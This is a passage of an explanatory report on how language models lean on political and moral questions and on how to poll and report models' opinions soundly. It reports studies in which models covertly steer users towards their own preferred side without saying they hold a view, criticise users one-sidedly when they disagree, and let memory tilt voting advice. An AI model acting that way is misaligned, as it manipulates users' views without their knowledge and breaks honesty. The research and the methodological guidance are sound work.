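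In the advocacy condition, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength, with an average ask influence of 3.87. They differed much more when the user wanted help thinking. These are the results for the hypothetical condition on public policy:

| Model | Strength of forced choice | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.37 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
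| Ministral 14B | 2.84 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.69 | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.76 | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.03 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

A forced answer can indicate which way a model's replies lean, even if the model usually hedges. Claude Sonnet 5 reached no verdict in 89% of its policy replies, yet those replies still leaned slightly towards the side it had chosen when forced, by 0.31 points (95% interval 0.14 to 0.47). Across all five subjects, every model's replies shifted towards its own side when the user wanted help, and the shift was more than four times as large on moral questions as on policy questions.

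By contrast, Muse Glimmer's forced positions had no measurable effect on its policy replies, even though it took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet did on only 4%. The two models' replies look almost the same. Balanced replies are therefore poor evidence that a model has no lean, and users may not notice a lean that appears when the model is forced to choose.

Own influence can also appear on some questions because one side has better arguments, which may lead a model to pick that side both in a survey and in advice. For example, one moral dilemma asks whether an executive should secretly read a competitor's confidential project information. Sonnet answered that the executive should not, and advised against it whichever way the user leaned, as most people would. Some of the difference between moral and policy questions may come from how one-sided the moral questions were.

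The test used a single English template for each condition, and every user said which way they leaned. The results could therefore differ with other wordings or with undecided users.

### The model's side inside its calculations

The researchers also examined the activations of the three models whose weights they could download (Ministral, Muse and Qwen). Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the side in the prompt matched the side the model had chosen when forced to pick one.

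The probe worked even where the replies gave almost no sign of the model's own side. On policy questions, Ministral's replies mostly followed the user, but the probe identified whether the user was on Ministral's side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. Probes trained on one condition also worked on the other two, and probes trained on some subjects worked on the rest.

Being able to read a signal doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers took the difference between the average activations when model and user agreed and when they disagreed, then pushed the activations in that direction, against the model's own side, while it wrote its reply. In the hypothetical condition, Qwen's average score went from +1.29 in favour of its own side to −1.76 against it. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's hardly moved. A push of the same size in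 a random direction had no such effect. In the advocacy condition, all three models kept arguing for the requested side at nearly full strength despite the push.

These experiments are good evidence that the direction can control which side Qwen and Ministral take in advice, but weaker evidence that the models normally depend on it, because removing it left the replies unchanged. The researchers think the models store the same information in more than one place. The strongest push garbled about half of Ministral's replies. A push half as strong shifted its advice the same way, though less far, and left 96% of the replies readable.

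The probe result makes it less likely that the answer format alone produces the forced answers. If Ministral's choices had been arbitrary, a probe could not have predicted them from its activations in a different kind of conversation. The result doesn't establish that the choices are beliefs. The researchers use "position" only for what a model does when forced to choose, and they acknowledge that the probe may partly pick up something broader about the assistant's persona.

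### What users learn about the model's view

Models rarely presented an opinion as their own. They did so in 8% of replies in the hypothetical condition and 15% in the advice condition, according to two classifiers, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the hypothetical condition, models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's choice, and in 16% when the user leaned towards it. Only 15% of the critical replies mentioned that the model had a view. Sonnet mentioned this in 42% of its critical replies, and Muse in none.

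*Advising or Convincing?* calls the rest covert steering, though that description fits some replies better than others. When one user doubted that it was acceptable to ask a friend about their rent, Sonnet offered to "stress-test" the idea and ended up suggesting that asking was usually fine. When another user thought it was acceptable, Sonnet offered to test that idea too, and again mildly favoured asking. Neither user could easily tell that Sonnet favoured the same side whatever the user thought.

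Grok opened all of its replies about student debt with "No." and gave a verdict on nearly every policy question, but it almost never called the verdict its own opinion. The classifiers therefore counted about 99% of its critical replies as undisclosed, even though any reader could see which side it took. The figure of 85% without disclosure measures how often models don't label a view as their own, so it overstates how often users can't tell which side a model takes.

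### Memory and voting advice in ChatGPT

Neither of these studies included a user's earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can draw on through its memory feature. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton University group's audit that included them. In the last four days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension. It sent political questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts, each twice with memory on and twice with it off. One question was which Senate candidate in Texas to vote for if the user's main concern was the cost of living.

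Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 scored the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which ones used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same settings, so the researchers compared the difference between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers without it. The first difference was about 0.1 points larger on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations.

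Individual answers could change far more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only 2 such recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

A poll through the programming interface leaves out this kind of personalization. The audit suggests that leaving it out has little effect on the average slant but hides differences between users. The audit may understate those differences, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The results are preliminary, and the audit didn't include survey questions, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's forced answers predict its election answers.

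Memory seems to matter much less than a lean the user states outright. In *Advising or Convincing?*, a stated lean moved GPT-5.6 Terra's policy replies by 2.75 points in either direction on a scale that ends at 4. The models, questions and scales differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### One-sided answers to political questions

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* tested whether six models gave balanced answers to controversial political questions, as Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains. It counted how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports these shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

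| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in all its other answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on trans rights, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the social media company Gab markets as conservative, mostly made left-leaning arguments.

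All of these percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, Claude and Grok differ by only one answer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so presenting only the other side might be accurate. The objection may be fair for some topics, but GPT-5.5 also backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and views on those policies depend heavily on values.

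OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in this test but wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish study. Gemini was the most balanced in this test and a distant second in the Swedish study. The two studies used different versions of the models, different languages and different issues, any of which could contribute to the discrepancy. The tasks also differed, since a question about whether the rich should pay more tax calls for a position, while a request for a report on the subject calls for an overview.

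### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

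The worst-case bias scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models of October 2025 scored about 30% lower. Bias was slight on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, didn't score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring absolute bias.

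OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in actual use show signs of political bias. But most of ChatGPT's replies have nothing to do with politics. If one in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of the political replies could show bias and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic tests models for even-handedness with pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays supporting a Democratic and a Republican health policy. The grader checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and quality of evidence. In November 2025 the test had 1,350 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave even-handed replies to 97% of them, Grok 4 to 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 to 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 94%, GPT-5 to 89% and Llama 4 Maverick to 66%. Anthropic's figures from April 2026 are 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to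 AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*.

These scores may be compatible with the *Post*'s finding that 43% of answers from Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly later model, contained only left-leaning arguments, because a model can write equally good essays for two opposing users and still favour one side when a third user asks an open question. In *Advising or Convincing?*, all six models did well when asked to argue for a given side, including Grok 4.6, which pushed its own side hardest in policy discussions. The study treats Anthropic's method as a version of its advocacy condition, which is a little unfair because Anthropic also includes requests for opinions and for analysis of evidence. Still, an average over many kinds of task can be high even if a model does badly on the few that resemble asking for advice.

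### Models as judges

Nearly all of these results rely on language models to score the replies, and those models may themselves be biased. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Radharapu and colleagues found that models that give neutral answers often take sides when they act as judges.

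The effect of a judge's slant depends on the study's design. Suppose a judge places every text one point too far to the left. In the Princeton audit, this error cancels out when the researchers compare answers with and without memory, and when they calculate ask influence, which is a difference between two scores. But it adds a point to a model's own influence wherever the model chose the left-wing side, and subtracts one wherever it chose the right-wing side. If a model mostly chose the left, its opinions would therefore seem to influence its policy advice more than they do. A simple count of left-leaning answers would be off by the number of texts the judge misplaced.

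Agreement between judges doesn't rule this out. The two judges' scores in *Advising or Convincing?* had a correlation of 0.98, but the judges could share a slant, and nobody has compared their scores with human ones. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded replies that included its own, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of a sample. People agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. The two graders' overall scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86, but with six models and one very low score, the correlation can be high even if the graders rank the other five differently.

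People can also judge slant in place of a model. According to Stanford's business school, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Using human readers avoids the slant of a model judge, but readers differ on where the middle is. It also measures only the slant that readers notice, and a reply like Sonnet's about rent could influence someone's opinion without seeming slanted.

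## How to design and report a poll of models

Anyone who polls language models has to choose the models, the wording, the answer options and the number of repeats. Experiments give good reasons to vary the wording and the order of the options, to allow neutral answers and to count refusals. They don't show which models belong on a panel, how many wordings are enough or when two wordings mean the same thing, so the pollster has to judge.

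### Before asking anything

Pollsters should start by writing down what they want to measure. A poll can describe the particular models on the panel, or treat them as a sample of language models in general. *New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for tests with right answers, between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The broader claim needs a wider margin of error. The choice of interface also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what answers the public gets should use the chat apps, while someone comparing models' default behaviour can use the programming interface without a system prompt.

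If a question leaves out facts that matter, the pollster can supply them. Whether a city should ban private cars from its centre depends on the city and the ban, so the pollster could describe a city of half a million people with good public transport, and a ban that exempts deliveries and disabled residents. If experts disagree about something that events will settle, the pollster can ask for a probability and a date so that someone can score the answers later. If the question depends on values, extra facts may not settle it, and the poll can only describe how the models answer.

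The pollster should then choose the models before seeing any answers and group them by developer and by family (versions that share most of their training). Grouping stops one company's many releases from deciding the result, although answers from different developers' models can still be highly correlated.

A poll of models should keep models that refuse to answer in its sample. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) studied models' predictions of how American voters would rate the 2024 presidential candidates. They left out models that gave no usable percentages, and they warn that the remaining models may be the ones most willing to make confident predictions. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump, so the list of models differed between the two candidates.

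### Writing and presenting the question

A poll's result can depend on how the question is worded, so a poll needs several wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends using six to ten and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. A paraphrase that adds a consideration, such as air pollution, is a different question, and its results should be reported separately.

The instructions for answering also have to match across versions of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analysed a multiple-choice test in which differences between four versions of the prompt explained only 2.7% of the variance in the overall result. A fifth version didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off. Scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance explained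 to 70%.

Pollsters should also settle on the wordings in advance. Otherwise they can try several and publish the one that gives the most newsworthy result. The same paper cites research on studies that use models to label text. That research found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could have reversed 68% of the statistically significant effects.

"Yes" should count for one side in half of the wordings and for the other side in the rest, because some models tend to agree with anything. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues tested political statements in paraphrased, negated and opposite versions, swapped the order of the answers, and sampled 30 replies to each prompt. They interpreted a model's stance on a statement only if it passed every test. This is a good standard for saying that a model favours one side, but the report should include how many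 statements failed, because otherwise a model that wavers on most topics can seem to have firm views.

Each option should appear equally often in each position. On *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes, reversing the scale barely changed the models' average score. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), however, reversing the answers usually reversed the direction of the effect under study. The researchers still numbered the options upwards from 1, so each number stood for the opposite answer, and the models may have been responding to the numbers rather than the answers. A pollster can't know in advance whether order will matter for a new question, and varying it takes little extra work.

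The pollster should offer "it depends" and "no view" as separate answers and count refusals separately from both. If it matters which way a model leans, the pollster can ask again in a new conversation without the neutral options. The report should show both sets of results side by side.

Adding wordings usually helps more than adding repeats. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models play 50 shoppers and tested whether the shoppers preferred sneakers or boots. For nearly every model, asking 20 wordings five times each detected a preference better than asking five wordings 20 times each. In artificial data from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, four calls divided between two models and two prompts gave more reliable scores than five calls to one model with one prompt.

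The right balance between repeats and models varies between questions, so a small pilot is useful. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, estimates how much of the variation comes from each source and then calculates whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for asking each question repeatedly, because it can change the average answer as well as the spread. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a temperature of zero raises the average score on a true/false test from 67% to 75%.

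The last step is to ask the question without any options and read a sample of the replies. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added free-text responses to their study partly because models may tend to agree with statements on an agree–disagree scale, and partly because free text is closer to how people use chatbots. If the free-text replies support a different conclusion from the answers models chose from the options, the report should give both.

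### From raw counts to a report

Suppose a pollster asks six models once each, "Should the city ban private cars from its centre?", and accepts only "yes" or "no". Models A1 and A2, from one developer, answer "yes". Models B1 and B2, from a second developer, split, with B1 answering "yes" and B2 "no". Model C, from a third developer, answers "yes", and model D, from a fourth, answers "no". The headline is "Four of six AI models say yes to banning cars".

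The pollster then runs a full poll, with six wordings, two option orders and five repeats of each combination. Each model gives 60 answers to a question with neutral options and another 60 to a separate forced question. In this invented example, every model complies with the forced question and no model chooses "no view". The columns from "For" to "Refused" show counts from the first question, and the last two columns show results from the forced one.

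| Model | For the ban | Against | It depends | Refused | For, when forced | Range across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 4 | 46 | 0 | 60% | 40–90% |
| A2 | 8 | 5 | 47 | 0 | 55% | 30–90% |
| B1 | 5 | 5 | 44 | 6 | 50% | 30–80% |
| B2 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 15 | 35% | 20–50% |
| C | 48 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 95% | 90–100% |
| D | 0 | 41 | 19 | 0 | 5% | 0–10% |

The headline came from the wording that produced the most support. With the third wording, "Should private cars stay out of the city centre?", only C supported the ban in most of its forced answers. A pollster who happened to start with that wording could have reported "Five of six AI models say no". Both headlines omit that four of the models most often answered "it depends".

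The pollster also reads ten free-text replies from each model. Most of them fit the table, but D gives a balanced answer in six of its ten replies, so its opposition is clearer when it has a list of options. The data support a sentence like this one:

> In November 2026, six models chose from a list of answers on whether to ban private cars from the centre of a city described to them. One usually supported the ban, one usually opposed it, and four mostly said that it depends.

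A longer report could add that three of those four models changed sides with the wording when they had to choose.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) includes a similar table for ten real models, which answered questions from the European Social Survey 20 times each. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral's large model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer every time on 15% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 77%. For their main analysis, the researchers kept only the questions that every model had answered. This made the models easier to compare but excluded eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions.

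### Intervals over wordings and developers

In the invented poll, exactly half of the 360 forced answers supported the ban. The usual formula for repeats treats all 360 as independent and gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, or a 95% interval of 45% to 55%. This is too narrow, because the 60 answers to each wording share the effect of that wording. Support for the six wordings was 68%, 52%, 38%, 65%, 42% and 35%. The standard deviation of these figures is 14.1 points, so

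standard error = 14.1 / √6 ≈ 5.8 points.

With only six values, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 35% to 65%.

The pollster can repeat the calculation with the models grouped by developer. Average support was 57.5% for the first developer's two models, 42.5% for the second's, 95% for C and 5% for D. The standard error is 18.6 points, and with four values the interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, from below 0% to above 100%. The poll therefore provides almost no information about how a fifth developer's model would answer, but the pollster can still use it to describe the six models on the panel.

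For a single model, the most useful interval is usually the one over wordings. A1's support averaged 60% across the six wordings, with an interval of 38% to 82%. If the pollster had asked A1 only the first wording, 60 times, the result would have been about 90%, with an interval of 82% to 98%. That interval would be accurate for the first wording but would exclude the 60% average.

Helm and Priebe showed how badly standard tests can fail when they treat answers to the same wording as independent. They divided 50 wordings of a message about sneakers into two halves and compared them as if they were about different products. Both halves were about the same product, so a test at the 5% level should have given a false positive 5% of the time. In some set-ups, two standard tests did so more than 80% of the time, because a wording tended to shift all the simulated shoppers' answers in the same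 direction. One model at a time played all the shoppers, so the problem may be smaller on a panel of different models.

Helm and Priebe calculate the average difference for each wording, then flip the signs of these differences at random and count how often the result is at least as large as the original. The same method can compare two models. C supported the ban more often than A1 on all six wordings. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs, and only two give a difference that large, so p = 2/64 ≈ 0.03. With five wordings, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 ≈ 0.06, so no difference can be significant at the 5% level, which is a practical reason to use at least six.

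More data from one set-up can make a confidence interval more misleading, because the interval narrows around that set-up's result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested 95% intervals based on one model judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

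### What the report should disclose

The *Disclosure Standards* of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), revised in June 2026, list 12 items that members must release with their results, including any use of AI to generate or process data. The standards cover research on public opinion, so they may not apply to models answering for themselves, but most of the items have a clear counterpart in a poll of models.

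Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues list 14 reporting items in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), which also covers research on the models themselves. They consulted 68 experts on a draft and 80 on a revised version, and kept the items that more than two thirds of the second group voted to include. The template, *GUIDE-LLM*, explains each item. The table compares both sets of rules with what a poll of models should disclose.

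| A poll of models should disclose | AAPOR | *GUIDE-LLM* |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model versions and dates | Dates, and how any AI responses were generated | Version and date of access |
| App or programming interface | Mode of data collection | Access route, and separate or continuing conversations |
| System prompt | Instructions and preceding context | System-wide instructions |
| Tools, web search and memory | No separate item | Tools, web search and memory |
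| Reasoning and sampling settings | No separate item | Both |
| Every wording, option and order | Exact wording and presentation | Exact prompts |
| Language | Languages offered | No separate item |
| Repeats of each wording | Number of completed interviews | Number of runs |
| Extraction method | Coding of answers, by people or software | Processing of outputs |
| Neutral answers and refusals, by model | Exclusions, with response details on request | Handling of unusable outputs |
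| Funding and ties to developers | Sponsor and funder | Funding and other ties |

Neither list requires results for each wording. A poll of models should report them, because an average can hide that a model switches sides when the question is reworded. *GUIDE-LLM* makes comparisons with other models optional because that item didn't get enough votes to be required.

Under AAPOR's rule on precision, researchers who didn't select their sample at random from a known list may report a margin of error only if they define it and describe the statistical model behind it. People who poll language models almost always choose the models by hand, so a margin of "plus or minus 5 points" needs an explanation of what could have varied.

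The exact version matters because developers update models without renaming them. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, cite an earlier finding that 27% of multiple-choice answers in OpinionQA differed between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) handles this well in a completed checklist, which gives the model identifiers and access dates and warns that the names used to call the models may later refer to different versions.

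### Opinion fuzzing

In December 2025, Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting, proposed "opinion fuzzing", which means putting a question to several models in many wordings and with several personas, such as an expert or a sceptic, and then studying how the answers vary. In a hypothetical example, he asks five models whether American solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030, using 20 wordings and four personas, for a total of 400 queries. He notes that successful entrants in AI forecasting competitions have averaged the answers of several models and runs.

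Varying the models and wordings is well supported, as is explaining the variation instead of just averaging it, which Gooen emphasises. Personas are harder to justify in a poll of models answering for themselves. A model that plays a sceptic is predicting what a sceptic would say, so the spread of answers depends on which characters the pollster invented. Personas can show how easily a prompt changes a model's answers, but those results should be reported separately from the answers the model gives without a persona.

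Gooen's example also adjusts the final estimate for biases, such as a wording that raises it by 12 points. With forecasts, past results can show which wordings produce estimates that are too high. On a question about values, nobody can tell whether one wording produces too high an estimate or another too low, so the pollster can report the 12-point gap but has no basis for correcting it.

A more speculative version has one model examine early answers and choose the later queries. This could find surprising effects with few queries, but some will be chance results that the search picked out. The pollster should retest the effects on new answers to a fixed set of prompts. Gooen warns that models with shared training may agree closely on a wrong answer, and more fuzzing would not reveal that.

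### Context and cost

Averaging can hide real dependence on context. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) argues that if two question orders give different results, the pooled number "is not a stable property of the model alone". That is correct, and it applies to A1's 60% in the invented poll, which combines results from 40% to 90%. Averaging makes sense for differences that should be irrelevant, such as which option comes first, if the report also gives the range. The report should give separate results for differences that could reasonably change the answer, such as city size or the user's circumstances.

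The queries in a full design cost little, even for a casual poll. Gooen estimated that 400 short queries would cost between $0.11 and $3.80 at late-2025 prices, depending on the model. Long reasoning would cost more, and writing equivalent questions and reading replies takes time. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can do some of the work by automatically reversing the order of the options, removing "don't know", and adding or removing a scale's midpoint.

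A small design can also get most of the benefit of a full one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that, in a safety test, using three prompts and three model judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A full design with five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Most of the variation in that test came from the judges, so the reduction in error could be different in an opinion poll.

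A reasonable minimum is three wordings, at least one of which reverses the meaning of "yes". Each is asked once in each option order, with neutral answers allowed, which takes six queries per model, or 36 for a panel of six. If all six answers take the same side, the pollster can say that the model leans that way, and otherwise can report the counts. A model choosing between two sides at random would pass this test 3% of the time, but in a panel of six such models, there is about a 17% chance that at least one would pass. The report should name the exact models, the date and the access route, print the three wordings, and give each model's neutral answers and refusals. A pollster with time for only one query per model can still publish the replies, as long as they are described in the headline as single answers to one wording.
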